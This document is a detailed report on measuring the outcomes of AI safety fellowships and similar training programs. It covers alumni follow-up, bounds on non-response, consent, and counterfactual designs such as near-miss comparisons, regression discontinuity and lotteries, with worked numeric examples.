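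The most avoidable mistake is to take the base rate only from people who answered a follow-up survey. If 30 of the 60 earlier graduates had replied, including 12 of the 15 with jobs, the base rate would have looked like 40% instead of 25%. Updating on another follow-up with the same problem would narrow the range around the wrong number without correcting it.

The bias can appear even in careful research. People in the German survey found work 4 to 7 percentage points more often than all newly unemployed people in the same regions. Van den Berg and colleagues could measure this gap because they had administrative records for everyone. Few programs have such records, and the bias in their data may be larger.

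A new AI safety fellowship might be tempted to use the 80% from *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?* as its base rate, but that figure covers only alumni who mention their fellowship on LinkedIn. Suppose they are 40% of all alumni, and the rest work in AI safety half as often. The rate for everyone would be

0.4 × 0.80 + 0.6 × 0.40 = 0.56

A fellowship with 30 people would then forecast 24 jobs when it should expect about 17.

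## Following alumni up and reporting the results

To forecast from its own base rate, a program has to find out what its earlier participants are doing now. For a small program this takes a few days per cohort, most of it spent trying to reach people who don't answer emails. Participants need to agree to be looked up later, so the program should start preparing before the first class.

### When to check

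Alumni take jobs, start further training and leave a field at different times, so one follow-up is not enough. For most bootcamps and fellowships, 6, 18 and 36 months after the last day are sensible times to check in with them.

| Months after the last day | What the program can learn | What is still unclear |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Who applied, who found work quickly, who went on to another fellowship | Whether the jobs last, and where people in further training will end up |
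| 18 | Who found a job after a second fellowship, a short grant or a long search | Where people who began doctorates will work |
| 36 | Who stayed in the field and who left it | How much the program still had to do with it |

A six-month check would miss even some alumni who move quickly. Kairos estimates that its most promising participants need five to nine months to start useful work. The check would also find some alumni in the middle of another fellowship, since more than a tenth of those in *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?* went on to one. Most of those fellowships have ended by 18 months, so a program that can run only one check should do it then.

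The 36-month check is mainly for finding out who left. Generation, an employment charity that trains mostly unemployed people for work in technology, sales, health care and skilled trades, surveys its graduates two to five years after they finish. In its *Global Alumni Survey 2025* (2025), 76% of respondents had jobs, but only 44% had worked continuously since their first job after the program. About 20% had a break in employment during the first two years, according to Generation's *The Data Behind the Durability*, and those people were less likely to earn a living wage later. A survey that asks only whether alumni have a job today will miss these gaps, so it is better to ask for a dated list of jobs, grants and courses since the program. With that list, an alumnus who ignores the first survey but answers the second still provides information for both dates.

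Ryan Kidd, co-executive director of MATS, has objected that even 6 to 18 months is a long time to wait, because he expects artificial general intelligence within a few years. But established programs don't have to wait, because they can look up earlier cohorts. People who left MATS in the summer of 2023 have already passed all three dates, and ARENA could look up its 2024 cohort now.

### Ways to find out

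| Method | Cost | Coverage | Usual errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survey | Little to send, more for reminders and payments | Whoever answers | Successful people answer more often and may describe their work generously |
| Search of public profiles | Perhaps ten minutes a person | Anyone with a current profile | Profiles go out of date, and job titles can hide what the work is for |
| Employer check | An email or two per job | Only jobs the program already knows about | Few errors about dates and hours, but no way to find missing jobs |
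| Official records | Little if there is a public register, otherwise months of negotiation | Nearly everyone in a licensed profession or on a national payroll | No record of what the work is for, and often no foreign jobs or grants |

A small program should start with public profiles, because they don't depend on alumni replying. At ten minutes each, looking up the 157 or so alumni of MATS's first four programs would take about 26 hours. The program can also use profiles to answer questions it left out of a survey. When a reader asked Clay, who compiled the LinkedIn data, how many fellows worked for frontier labs, he could estimate that 4.5% did so outside the safety teams.

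A survey can then fill in what profiles leave out, such as how someone divides their time or why they stopped applying. BlueDot Impact's *2022 AI Alignment Course Impact* used both methods. MATS told a reader in 2024 that it was researching where each alumnus had ended up, because its survey was incomplete and the information was usually public. Checking with employers is worthwhile only for doubtful cases, such as a job title that could mean either safety or capabilities work.

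AI agents have made searching much easier, but they produce false matches and miss real ones. Kairos removed false matches by having staff check each one. To estimate how many people its agent missed, staff could also check a random sample of those it rejected. Kairos' *Contract Software Engineer*, a job advertisement, says its main programs have trained more than 1,000 people, so the 80 or so known jobs amount to at most about 8%. Suppose the agent rejected 920 people and staff found one safety job in a random sample of 50 of them. That would suggest the agent missed about 18 jobs, making the total about 98 instead of 80.

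Official records are the best check on a survey, because they show what happened to the people who didn't answer. Researchers used such records to find the gap of 4 to 7 percentage points in the German study of job seekers. An alumni survey could easily be further off, because people who have left a field have to say so to those who trained them for it.

### What missing answers can hide

The 72 respondents to MATS's 2024 survey were 46% of the alumni of its first four programs, and 78% of them, or 56 people, did alignment work. That leaves about 85 people. If none of those 85 did alignment work, the share among all alumni was

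0.46 × 0.78 + 0.54 × 0 ≈ 0.36

and if all of them did, it was

0.46 × 0.78 + 0.54 × 1 ≈ 0.90

So the survey alone is consistent with anything from 36% to 90%. The range is 54 percentage points wide because 54% of people didn't answer, and it would be that wide whatever the others had said.

Neither extreme is likely. What matters to a funder is how different the missing people would have to be to change the decision:

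| Share of non-respondents doing alignment work | Share of all alumni |
|---|---|
| 0% | 36% |
| 30% | 52% |
| 50% | 63% |
| 65% | 71% |
| 78%, the same as respondents | 78% |
| 100% | 90% |

A funder who would support MATS at any rate above 50% doesn't need to worry much about non-respondents, since their rate would have to be below about 26% to bring the overall rate under 50%. A funder who requires 70% needs to know much more about the non-respondents. The figures also don't describe recent participants, because all 72 respondents come from the earliest programs. *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*, a Cognitive Revolution podcast episode with Kidd, gives the number of MATS alumni as 446, so the respondents are about 16% of them.

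A response rate depends on who is counted in the denominator. For QILT's *2021 International Graduate Outcomes Survey*, researchers approached 119,765 graduates of Australian institutions and received 38,188 completed surveys. QILT reports a response rate of 33.6%, after excluding 6,087 people who refused, unsubscribed, had unusable contact details or were outside the survey's scope. Counting everyone approached, the rate would be 31.9%. The difference matters more in a small program. If 12 of 30 alumni answer and 8 have dead email addresses, the organizers could report a response rate of 40% or 55%. They should report 40%, because the people they couldn't reach are also missing from the results.

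Some alumni surveys get very few responses. The University of Waterloo's *Alumni Impact Study* (2026) had a response rate of 4.6%, counting people who only partly finished, and describes this as comparable to the average for such surveys. It reports that more than 80% of alumni earn above Canada's average income. Based on the responses alone, the share among all alumni could be anywhere from about 4% to 99%.

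People also skip individual questions. The unsigned analysis of the 2025 MATS alumni survey counts a blank as "no," so anyone who skipped the question about funding appears to have received none. This is cautious, but it mixes reported answers with assumed ones. A separate column for blanks would keep them apart.

Generation gets a much higher response rate than Waterloo, even though its alumni are far more scattered. Generation (2024) reports that its average response rate rose from 27% in 2023 to 41% in 2024, and the rate reached 48% in 2025. In India and Kenya, it was close to 60% in 2024. But the 2025 survey report doesn't give the response rate, and the web page presenting the results, Generation's *2025 Global Alumni Survey* (2025), describes the 76% in work as a share of "alumni." Since 48% answered, the share of all alumni in work could be between about 36% and 88%.

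Some evidence suggests the true rate is not near the bottom of that range. The employment rate was also 76% in 2024, when fewer people answered. If only 50% of the additional respondents in 2025 had been employed, the overall rate should have fallen to about 72%. But the two surveys cover different countries and graduation years, and the reported share earning a living wage rose from 58% to 73% between them. The mix of respondents may therefore have changed enough to hide a lower employment rate among the additional respondents.

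### Narrowing the range

The quickest way to narrow the range is to look up the people who didn't answer. Suppose MATS searched for the 85 alumni who didn't respond, found 70 of them, and learned that 45 of those 70 did alignment work. Adding the 56 respondents who did alignment work would make 101 of 157 people, or 64%. If the 15 people it couldn't find all did alignment work too, the share would be 74%. The range would therefore narrow from 54 percentage points to 10.

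This assumes the searches are accurate, which MATS could test by also looking up the 72 people who answered. If the profiles were misleading about 10 of those 72, MATS would know roughly how far to trust the profiles of the others.

Where profiles are thin, a program can pay for answers. It doesn't have to pay everyone. A commenter on the AI safety audit suggested offering rejected applicants $50 to say what they were doing now, and the same would work for alumni who ignored a free survey. If MATS chose 20 of its 85 non-respondents at random, 18 answered and 9 of those did alignment work, the estimate for all alumni would be

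0.46 × 0.78 + 0.54 × 0.50 ≈ 0.63

With such a small sample, the true share could plausibly be from about 50% to 75%, but this is still a large improvement for $900. The people to contact have to be chosen at random, because if staff contact the 20 they remember best, they will probably reach the ones who did well.

Programs can easily compare people who answered at once with those who needed several reminders. If the late group is doing worse, people who never answered are probably doing worse still. MATS rightly says that adding back only the two late replies from alumni in capabilities work would be misleading, because several other alumni also answered late. The sensible next step is to tabulate all the late replies, since they are the closest thing MATS has to answers from its non-respondents.

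A program also knows something about everyone from their applications. In the comments on *2022 AI expert survey results*, a survey researcher recommends collecting background facts about non-respondents, seeing how they differ from respondents, and checking whether those differences go with different answers. Suppose a cohort has 12 people with research experience and 18 without:

| | People | Answered | In the field, among those who answered |
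|---|---|---|---|
| With research experience | 12 | 10 | 8 (80%) |
| Without | 18 | 5 | 1 (20%) |

The survey gives 9 of 15, or 60%. But experienced people were much more likely to answer. Giving each group its proper weight lowers the estimate to

(12 × 0.80 + 18 × 0.20) / 30 = 0.44

This correction works only if people who answer have had similar careers to people with the same background who don't. Someone who has given up on the field may not answer for that reason, and application forms can't show this.

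### Consent and personal data

Thomas-Walters points out that programs collected application scores to choose participants, not to study careers. She recommends asking past applicants for fresh consent or writing a legitimate-interests assessment, which in British and European law is a documented argument that the reason for using personal data outweighs the intrusion. Analysts should replace names with codes and report no individual's result. For future rounds, a checkbox on the application form is enough.

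The form should also describe the follow-up and ask permission for it: "May we check public sources such as LinkedIn 6, 18 and 36 months from now, and include the result in published totals? Your answer will not affect your application." Rejected applicants should see the same question, since a program may later want to compare them with participants.

Talent Beyond Boundaries helps refugees find skilled work abroad. Under its *Privacy & Data Protection Policy*, people consent when they register in its catalog, and active candidates, about whom it stores much more, sign a separate written agreement. A training program could likewise ask alumni for separate permission to search their public profiles and to call their employers, because a call reveals to the employer that someone is checking.

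People who refuse should stay in the denominator as "unknown." If the program drops them, it will create the same bias as a low response rate while appearing to have traced everyone.

People can be identified from small numbers even without names. Former colleagues could probably identify the one MATS respondent working on capabilities. A program with 26 participants can publish broad categories for each cohort and detailed ones only for several cohorts combined. It shouldn't use privacy as a reason to leave out unwelcome outcomes altogether.

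### What 17 programs publish

Thomas-Walters, a professional evaluator who is new to AI safety, used AI to search for outcome claims by 17 programs and then checked each figure against the program's own pages. She counted how many published the following:

| Practice | Programs out of 17 |
|---|---|
| A comparison group of any kind | 0 |
| The response rate of the survey behind their outcome claims | 2 |
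| The full cost per outcome, including overheads | 1 |
| Outcome measures chosen before a cohort ran | 0 |
| Caveats alongside the headline figure | 2 |

The count covers only what is public, so a program with a careful private evaluation gets no credit for it. It also has four entries for Kairos, one for the organization and three for its programs, so the 17 entries represent about 14 organizations. The zeros are still a poor result after allowing for both points. Thomas-Walters is sympathetic to the programs, most of which are short, small and run by people with no training in evaluation. She wrongly describes Kairos's retrospective as a look at around 80 people. Kairos searched its records of everyone and found 80 in jobs.

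She also argues that the programs with the most money share the fewest details. AI Safety Camp, which runs on $60,000 to $300,000 a year, is the only one of the 17 to have commissioned an outside assessment and published it in full. BlueDot Impact has raised $35 million and publishes its 25% figure without a definition or a denominator. Kidd replied that the camp commissioned its assessment because it was struggling to raise money, and that MATS has the most money of all and shares a lot of data. MATS is one of the two programs that publish a response rate, which weakens the pattern. But if Kidd is right about the camp, programs produce evidence when funders demand it, and the large funders have not publicly demanded much of it.

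Programs with small budgets should still report their costs. Future Academy, a fellowship that was not in the audit and had about two full-time staff, reported a total cost of $229,726 including salaries, or about $11,000 per fellow. It also assessed a control group, and warned that its conclusions could easily change within six months.

ML4Good, which was not among the 17, has made the clearest change since the audit. The assessment it published in response also gives a full cost per outcome, though ML4Good did not choose its measures before the cohorts ran. MATS has not promised a comparison group in its updated analysis.

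One commenter thought the audit was a distraction. The commenter argued that programs at this stage plainly work, so they should pick a short-term measure of performance and hire a talented manager to improve it. But the audit was meant to find out whether the programs work, and a manager paid to raise a poorly chosen number will raise it whether or not the program improves. The objection is stronger against expensive studies than against a week spent looking people up.

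### Who should evaluate

A program's own staff know their alumni and can find them easily, but their salaries depend on the result. A funder can compare programs and insist on seeing their records, but it also has a reputation to protect, since a bad result reflects on the grant it made. An outsider has less at stake but may not know which jobs matter.

In the replies to the audit, Kidd wrote that an independent analysis isn't necessarily better than the usual arrangement, in which Coefficient Giving investigates its grantees in detail and keeps the results private. He thinks Coefficient Giving employs most of the best evaluators in AI safety, and that judging a program requires a detailed understanding of the research. A critic answered that independent evaluation is almost universally accepted as better, and that choosing the best available grant is a different task from measuring what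 a program achieved. Kidd then agreed that a capable independent team would be preferable and said he would fund one himself if that weren't a conflict of interest. He still doubted whether anyone could hire the people for it.

That doubt applies much more to judging the research than to tracking jobs. Few people have the expertise to judge whether a line of research reduces the risk from AI, and they disagree with one another. With a clear definition of what counts, an outsider with no background in AI safety can find out online whether someone has a job at a safety organization 18 months after a fellowship, and can send the few difficult cases to a specialist. Thomas-Walters suggests that whoever classifies the jobs shouldn't know which people took part in the program.

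In such a small field, outside evaluators usually have some connection to the program they evaluate, as Arb Research did with AI Safety Camp. Arb disclosed its ties and still published estimates that were unflattering to the camp, so readers could judge the work for themselves.

They can't do that with Coefficient Giving's private investigations. Another commenter wished it would publish its analyses of grants above $10 million, since it has already spent the time on them. Grantmakers may worry that publication would make their staff less frank, or reveal things that a program told them in confidence. GiveWell nevertheless publicly discusses reviews of its past grants. *Looking Back to Give Better* (2026) explains that a program in Nigeria was about twice as cost-effective as GiveWell's staff had expected, and attributes this partly to economies of scale and efficiency and partly to the fall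 in the Nigerian currency. The explanation shows readers that some of the good result was luck, which a bare statement that the grant had "exceeded expectations" would have hidden.

For most programs, it would be enough for staff to collect contact details and consents, an outsider to look up the alumni and count them, and the funder to pay for this and make publication a condition of the grant.

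### Shared standards and a shared database

Coefficient Giving may soon ask programs to do more to track their alumni's outcomes. After its first open call for organizations that help people into high-impact careers, it reported a "wide range" in how applicants monitored their outcomes, and said it was considering an internal project to set and share clearer standards. The call covered AI, global health, animal welfare and other causes, drew 474 applications, and led to 28 grants worth about $13 million. Coefficient Giving judged the most common types of grant by how many career transitions they would produce for the money. If one applicant counts any new job and another counts only jobs that lasted a year, this comparison favors the first.

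Other funders want the same thing. *Improving Impact Infrastructure in the Talent Space* reports that all but one of the funders it covers considered standard indicators essential, mainly for comparing organizations. Nearly all of them saw low adoption as a great risk. Funders are well placed to solve that problem because they can require the indicators in grant reports. But a standard with 40 indicators will still fail, because a program with three staff will guess most of the answers.

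Kairos is working on Talent Commons, a shared database of program participants and job applicants from across the field. Kairos has been piloting it with several American organizations, and its job advertisement lists MATS, BlueDot, Horizon, Constellation and 80,000 Hours as examples of the organizations it should serve. Employers would use the database to find candidates, and Kairos hopes it could also track the impact of programs. A shared record would let an evaluator count each job once, even if the person had been through several programs.

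The two uses are hard to combine. People who have left the field have more reason to delete their profiles than people looking for safety jobs, who need to keep theirs current. Kairos rightly promises that people will be able to see everything in their profile and opt out at any time. But if those who leave the field opt out more often, the database will make programs look better than they are. An evaluator would need to know at least how many people each program entered in the database and how many have since withdrawn.

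People may also feel differently about being found by an employer than about being counted by an evaluator, so Talent Commons should ask about each separately. Kairos's advertisement calls for strong controls on who can see what, and a log of every access. 80,000 Hours's advertisement on Escape the City for someone to expand its own candidate database lists a better framework for "data provenance, consent, and acceptable use" among the first year's goals.

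### What a report should contain

A program can publish the following on one page, with the details in an appendix:

1. The dates of the program, and how many people applied, got places, started and finished.
2. The definition of each outcome, and the date on which the program fixed it.
3. How many participants already worked in the field or had a job offer when they arrived.
4. What participants said they would do on the last day, sorted by what they were doing later.
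5. Results after 6, 18 and 36 months, as numbers of people out of everyone who started.
6. Separate rows for long-term jobs, short contracts and grants, further training, capabilities work, other work, people still looking, and unknown.
7. How many of the results came from surveys, public profiles, employers and official records.
8. How many people the program tried to reach and how many answered, counting refusals and dead addresses as missing.
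9. The lowest and highest possible rates given the missing answers, then a best estimate and the reason for it.
10. What happened to similar people who did not take part, or a plain statement that nobody has checked.
11. The full cost, including salaries and overheads, and who paid it.
12. Who collected the data, who classified the jobs, and what ties they have to the program or its funders.
13. Any change in definitions or dates since the last report, with the old and new figures side by side.

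## Estimating what the program changed

Tracing all of a program's alumni shows how many entered the field, but not how many would have entered it without the program. That second number is hard to estimate because programs admit people for their motivation and skill, which also help people find jobs on their own.

Suppose 100 people apply for 30 places on a fellowship. Fifty are strong applicants with a 60% chance of entering the field whatever happens, and the other fifty have a 20% chance. The selectors judge well and admit mostly strong applicants. Even if the fellowship has no effect on anyone, the expected results look like this:

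| | Strong applicants | Other applicants | Enter the field |
|---|---|---|---|
| Admitted | 27 | 3 | 16.8 of 30 (56%) |
| Rejected | 23 | 47 | 23.2 of 70 (33%) |

Alumni do better than rejected applicants by 23 percentage points. The whole gap is selection bias, meaning that it comes from who is in each group, so better selection would widen it.

Research grants show how large this bias can be. Across 14 grant programs in Europe and North America, 26% of the scientists who won an early-career grant later won another, compared with 15% of those who applied and lost. Among those who only just won or lost, the figures were 20% and 18%, so comparing similar people reduced the gap from 11 percentage points to 2.

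### Asking alumni what they would have done

The cheapest method is to ask alumni what they would be doing now if the program had turned them down, and to subtract those who say they would have the same job. This works only if alumni can imagine what they would have done otherwise and will describe it candidly to the organization that helped them.

In MATS's 2024 survey, 78% said their publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without the program. Someone who sees a 10% chance that MATS made the difference can honestly answer "possibly," so the combined figure could reflect a large effect or a small one. The survey's answers about timing are easier to use. The program had brought publication forward by more than six months according to 10%, and by one to six months according to 14%.

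Thomas-Walters, who audited the AI safety programs, was most struck that 30% of MATS alumni said they would have taken part without a stipend. She suspects that people this motivated would have entered the field without MATS. That is plausible, but people may also be willing to take part unpaid because they expect the program to help them a great deal.

Detailed accounts from individuals are more useful than checkbox answers. Ryan Kidd of MATS cites two founders. Marius Hobbhahn said that Apollo Research, a safety lab, would not exist without MATS. Jesse Hoogland said that the research agenda at Timaeus would probably have emerged anyway, but more than a year later. An evaluator could check either account by asking the co-founders and early funders.

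A program can also test how well people predict what they would do without it. It can ask every applicant, on a form that the selectors don't see, for the percent chance that they will be working in AI safety in 18 months if the program rejects them. It can later check how many of the rejected applicants are. If they said 50% on average and 30% are working in AI safety, the admitted applicants' answers are probably too high as well.

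### Comparing before and after

A before-and-after comparison measures what participants were doing when they arrived and what they are doing later, and counts the difference as the program's effect. This assumes that nothing would have changed without the program. People tend to enroll in a course when they have already decided to change jobs, so many would have moved anyway. That decision probably explains some of the rise in science and technology jobs that Gallup found among 2U's bootcamp graduates. In a field growing as fast as AI safety, everyone's job prospects may also improve during the program.

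Adding a comparison group helps. Fodor and Tidmarsh (2024) surveyed people who attended EAGx conferences, which are regional meetings of the effective altruism movement, and people who did not. They used a method called difference-in-differences, which subtracts the change in the comparison group from the change among participants. If the share of attendees with a job in some field rose from 30% to 45% over a year, and the share among non-attendees rose from 20% to 30%, the estimated effect would be

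(45 − 30) − (30 − 20) = 5 percentage points

The two groups can start from different levels, as they do here, but they must have been changing in the same direction and at the same rate. That may not be true here, because people who sign up for a conference may already have been growing more interested. Thomas-Walters notes that the conferences had an admissions process, which Fodor and Tidmarsh could have used to find a better comparison group.

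### Near-miss applicants

A program can estimate what it changed for its participants as a group by comparing them with applicants who were just as interested but did not get in. Jamie Bernardi, who ran BlueDot's AI Safety Fundamentals courses, wrote in 2024 that organizers will "never know the counterfactual," because people take a course when they are already interested in the subject. That is true of what any one participant would have done without the course.

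The best comparison group is near-miss applicants, whose scores were close to that of the last person admitted. The program takes, say, the ten lowest-scoring people it offered a place and the ten highest-scoring people it rejected, and looks up all twenty after 18 months. It should count everyone it offered a place, including those who declined or dropped out, because leaving them out would again select the more committed people for one side of the comparison.

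The method assumes that the two groups would have had similar careers without the program. This is reasonable if application scores are imprecise. Thomas-Walters cites a senior researcher's early and later ratings of the promise of 60 junior AI safety researchers. The average hardly changed, but the changes in individual ratings had a standard deviation of 1.37 points on a ten-point scale. If two people's ratings changed independently with that spread, the person who started half a point behind would end up ahead about 40% of the time. Selectors can therefore tell strong applicants from weak ones but still be close to guessing when they choose between applicants near the cutoff.

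The best-known near-miss study of careers concerns scientists. In the Netherlands, recent PhDs compete for a "Veni" grant of €250,000, and committees fund every proposal above a line. Bol, de Vaan and van de Rijt (2018), in *The Matthew effect in science funding*, compared the two applicants just above the line in each competition with the two just below it:

| | Just above the line | Just below the line |
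|---|---|---|
| Later applied for a mid-career grant | 59% | 40% |
| Later won one | 26% | 10% |
| Full professor 10 to 16 years later | 28% | 19% |

The groups had similar publication records beforehand, and winning the grant did not noticeably improve them. Much of the gap arose because many of the losers stopped applying. In the table, 44% of the winners who applied for a mid-career grant got one (26 ÷ 59), compared with 25% of the losers who applied. If the losers had applied as often as the winners and still succeeded 25% of the time, about 15% of them would have won a grant instead of 10%. The losers who stopped applying had decided not to compete again. Bol and colleagues found that they were not leaving academia or moving abroad.

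A near-miss comparison measures the difference between getting in and being turned down, but a funder wants to know the difference between the program existing and not existing. If rejection discourages people, part of the measured gap is harm to the near-miss group, and the program looks better than it is. But near-miss applicants may get into a similar program instead. Comparing MATS fellows with people who went to ERA, for example, would show only how much better MATS is than ERA, and would understate what either does for someone who would otherwise have had no training. A program should therefore record which other programs its rejected applicants attended.

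Looking up people's careers can itself favor alumni. Fellows often mention a fellowship on LinkedIn, which makes them easier to identify and their later work look more like AI safety. This is another reason why the person who classifies the jobs shouldn't know who took part.

### Regression discontinuity

Near-miss applicants are still slightly weaker on average than the people just above them. Regression discontinuity is a way to allow for that. Instead of comparing two groups directly, the evaluator uses a wider range of applicants to see how outcomes rise with application scores, and then looks for a sudden jump at the cut-off. In this invented example, the program admits everyone who scores 70 or more:

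| Application score | Working in the field after 18 months |
|---|---|
| 55 to 60 | 30% |
| 60 to 65 | 34% |
| 65 to 70 | 38% |
| **Cut-off** | |
| 70 to 75 | 57% |
| 75 to 80 | 61% |
| 80 to 85 | 65% |

About 15 of the 19 points in a near-miss comparison (57 − 38) come from getting in. The other 4 come from higher scores, since each band does about 4 points better than the one below it even where admission doesn't change.

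Some people above the cut-off decline their places, and a program may make exceptions for a few below it. The evaluator allows for this by dividing:

effect of taking part = jump in the outcome ÷ jump in the share who take part

If 80% of people just above the cut-off attended and nobody below it did, the effect would be 15 ÷ 0.80, or about 19 points.

Comparing applicants just above and just below an admission cut-off assumes that nothing else changes abruptly at the cut-off. This assumption fails if staff know the cut-off and move a favored applicant above it, or if applicants above it are more likely to answer the follow-up survey.

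Dobbie and Fryer (2015), in *The Impact of Voluntary Youth Service on Future Outcomes*, applied the method to Teach For America, which places recent graduates in schools in poor areas for two years. In 2007 the organization began combining its interview ratings into a single score. It set no official cut-off, but worked down the list until it had filled its places, and gave borderline applicants a second review in which the score counted but was not decisive. Dobbie and Fryer therefore tried every possible cut-off and kept the one that best matched the actual decisions. Crossing that cut-off raised an applicant's chance of completing the two years by about 36 percentage points.

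They then surveyed the 2007 applicants, roughly a year after those who served had finished their two years. Serving raised the chance of working in education by an estimated 43 percentage points. Since participation jumped by 36 points at the cut-off, this estimate implies that the share working in education jumped by about 15 points there.

Only 31.2% of the applicants responded, and alumni did so more often than the others (39.8% compared with 26.6%). That would make a simple comparison of the two groups unreliable, but this design depends on whether the response rate jumps at the cut-off, and it did not. Dobbie and Fryer also checked that interviewers had not adjusted scores to get applicants over the cut-off. This would have been difficult, since interviewers scored applicants months before anyone knew how many places there would be. Applicants on either side of the cut-off had similar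 backgrounds, except that those above it had slightly lower college grades. Respondents on the two sides may still differ in unmeasured ways.

The same survey asked whether people wanted to work in education in the future. The estimated effect was also large, but too imprecise to distinguish from zero. An evaluation that measured only plans would therefore have found no clear effect, although the program had moved many people into education. But Teach For America gives its members a teaching job for two years, which a five-week bootcamp does not, and some members presumably just kept that job.

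Teach For America also runs a tutoring fellowship for college students, which is a closer match. *Tutor-to-Teacher Pipeline* (Jung, Robinson and Loeb, 2025) used the admission cut-off in seven rounds between 2021 and 2024, with about 6,000 applicants, to estimate the fellowship's effect. Tutoring raised the share who later applied to the main teaching program from 6.7% to nearly 19%. The increase was about 14 percentage points among students who were not studying education, though that estimate is imprecise, and tutoring had little effect on education students. They had already committed to teaching, so a few months of tutoring could do less to change their plans. An AI safety fellowship that admits people for their commitment to AI safety may have a similarly small effect.

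These are applications to one organization, and Jung and colleagues could not see whether the students who didn't tutor became teachers by another route. Some of the effect may be a change in how students entered teaching rather than in whether they did. A program that counted only its alumni's applications to its own partner organizations would also miss people who entered the field by other routes.

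### A lottery among qualified applicants

A lottery removes selection bias. The program decides which applicants are qualified, draws names from that group at random, and later compares everyone it drew with everyone it didn't. Any differences between the two groups at the start should be due to chance, including differences nobody measured. As with near misses, the comparison must include people who won a place but didn't use it.

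The best example is a study of summer programs in science, technology, engineering and mathematics (STEM) at an elite American technical university. *STEM Summer Programs for Underrepresented Youth Increase STEM Degrees* (Cohodes, Ho and Robles, 2022) follows applicants from 2014 to 2016, nearly all from groups underrepresented in these fields. The university ran three programs for students in the summer before their last year of high school: six weeks on campus, one week on campus, and six months mostly online. The sample was 2,084 students (J-PAL, *The Effects of STEM Summer Programs on College Major, Persistence, and Graduation*).

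At the end of the summer, 93% of the students who had been offered places planned to major in a STEM subject, as did 93% of those who had not. By that measure, the programs had no effect. Within six years of leaving high school, however, 64% of the students offered a place in either campus program had earned a STEM degree, compared with 52% of the control group. The figure for the online program was 55%, and its difference from the control group could be due to chance.

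If everyone who earned a STEM degree had planned to, about 56% of the planners in the control group followed through (52 ÷ 93), compared with about 69% of the planners offered a campus program. The students were no more interested in a STEM major than before. Cohodes and colleagues think the main reason for the difference is that the programs taught students how to apply to better colleges, where more people finish their degrees. An offer of a place in the six-week program raised enrollment at the host university from about 6% to over 20%.

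The data on plans are weaker than the data on degrees. College records covered almost everyone, but only 65% of the control group answered the survey that fall, compared with 85% to 90% of the students offered places. Answers to another question in the same survey did differ, with students offered the six-week or online program more likely to say they wanted a STEM career.

The trial also shows why before-and-after comparisons can mislead. The share of students planning a STEM major had fallen from 93% to about 83% by the time they were in college. An evaluator who followed only the participants might have blamed the programs, but interest fell just as much in the control group.

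University staff did not want to leave their best applicants to chance, so they guaranteed each top-ranked student a place and used a lottery to decide which of the three programs the student joined. The next group drew lots between the online program and no program. Neither lottery compared the six-week program directly with no program, so the researchers had to use the online program as a link, which assumes that it would have helped both groups about equally. They found little sign that this assumption distorted the results. A fellowship could make a similar compromise by admitting its 20 best applicants outright and filling the last 10 places by lottery from the next 20.

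Even when a program assigns places by lottery, the comparison can go wrong after the draw. Animal Advocacy Careers, a nonprofit that helps people find work helping animals, randomized applicants for a one-hour advice call (134 applicants) and a nine-week online course (321). It turned down half the applicants for each service, and they formed the control groups. Six months after applying, the share of people who said they had found a new role in which they could help animals was about 10 percentage points higher among those offered a call than in the control group. The two groups' career plans did not differ significantly. The share who reported a small change in their long-term plans was about 20 percentage points higher among people offered the course than in its control group.

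The calls and the courses had effects of similar size on people's plans, and the effect of the calls may have fallen short of significance only because that trial was smaller. The results therefore don't establish that calls change what people do while courses change what they plan. When another research group, Rethink Priorities, reanalyzed the data, none of the differences in either trial was significant.

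The larger problem was that many people, especially in the control groups, didn't answer the second survey, so chance no longer decided who was in the comparison. If control group members who had found good jobs on their own were less likely to reply to an organization that had turned them away, the services would look more effective than they were. Animal Advocacy Careers also checked LinkedIn 7.5 to 13 months after people applied, which avoids this problem, and considered the results promising. A reader who had discussed the study with the organization urged it to follow up that way again. Other programs should plan to do this from the start and treat the survey as an extra.

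### The argument over AI safety fellowships

Thomas-Walters proposed a comparison that needs no new cohort, because the programs she audited already have numerical application scores. An evaluator could use scores from past rounds to identify applicants on both sides of the cut-off, look them up, and compare the share of each group working full-time on AI safety 18 months after the decision. Publications would be a second outcome. Neither outcome requires a survey.

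Kidd's first objection was that MATS exists to get talented people into AI safety faster, whether or not they would have arrived eventually. Thomas-Walters replied that this makes a study easier, because the time until someone's first job can also be observed from outside the program. Aiming for speed does affect when to measure outcomes, however. If a fellowship gets people into jobs after 6 months that they would otherwise have found after 24, a comparison at 18 months will show a large effect and one at 36 months will show none. Both results would be correct, so a program that aims at speed should report how many months sooner its participants found jobs.

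He also pointed out that mentors, not MATS staff, choose the fellows. The mentors are unpaid volunteers who want to work only with the best people. A randomized round might give them weaker fellows and waste their time, which he considers scarcer than fellows. Because he expects artificial general intelligence soon, he thinks every cohort counts and a trial's results would come late. He would rather find a quicker measure, such as having a panel of experts assess each fellow's research at the end of the program.

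These are serious objections to a lottery. As Thomas-Walters answered, they don't apply to her proposal, which would not change who gets in and would use cohorts whose 18 months have already passed. Another commenter did want MATS to randomize one round, and thought it might be worth the drawbacks because it would show how the program helps as well as whether it does. A third suggested that a lottery could be fair if applicants knew the rules in advance and those who lost received a certificate saying they had qualified.

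Mentor selection complicates a cut-off study because no single score decides who gets in, but comparing near-miss pairs may work nearly as well. If each mentor ranked a shortlist, the last person chosen and the first one passed over would form a pair. With 57 mentors, as in mid-2025, one round could yield up to 57 pairs, minus any in which another mentor took the runner-up. MATS would only have to keep the shortlists.

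A different problem, raised by someone who had worked on admissions for ML4Good, is that comparing the 15th applicant with the 16th doesn't show how a bootcamp affected the best three people in a group of 15. The bootcamps run mainly for those three, who may achieve more than the other 12 put together. A commenter who works at the Centre for Effective Altruism made a similar point about a cohort of 60 in which one person might account for half the impact.

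Thomas-Walters agreed that the method measures the effect only near the cut-off. She argued that the strongest applicants are also the most likely to find a safety job on their own, so the program may make the most difference to the people who barely got in. The tutoring study, in which students already committed to teaching changed little, fits this argument. The argument is less convincing about what people do once they are in the field. A strong researcher who would have found a job anyway might still do much better work because of a mentor, and a count of jobs wouldn't show the improvement. She concluded that a cut-off study can help a funder decide whether a fellowship should take 70 people instead of 60, but can't settle whether the fellowship should exist.

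The ML4Good commenter also said that the program's cut-off isn't arbitrary, because it admits everyone who meets a fixed standard, however many that is. This isn't a problem for the method, which doesn't need an arbitrary cut-off. But scorers who know the standard in advance may round a likable applicant up. A program can check for this by counting how many applicants scored just above the cut-off and how many scored just below it. A cluster just above it would suggest that scorers had rounded some applicants up.

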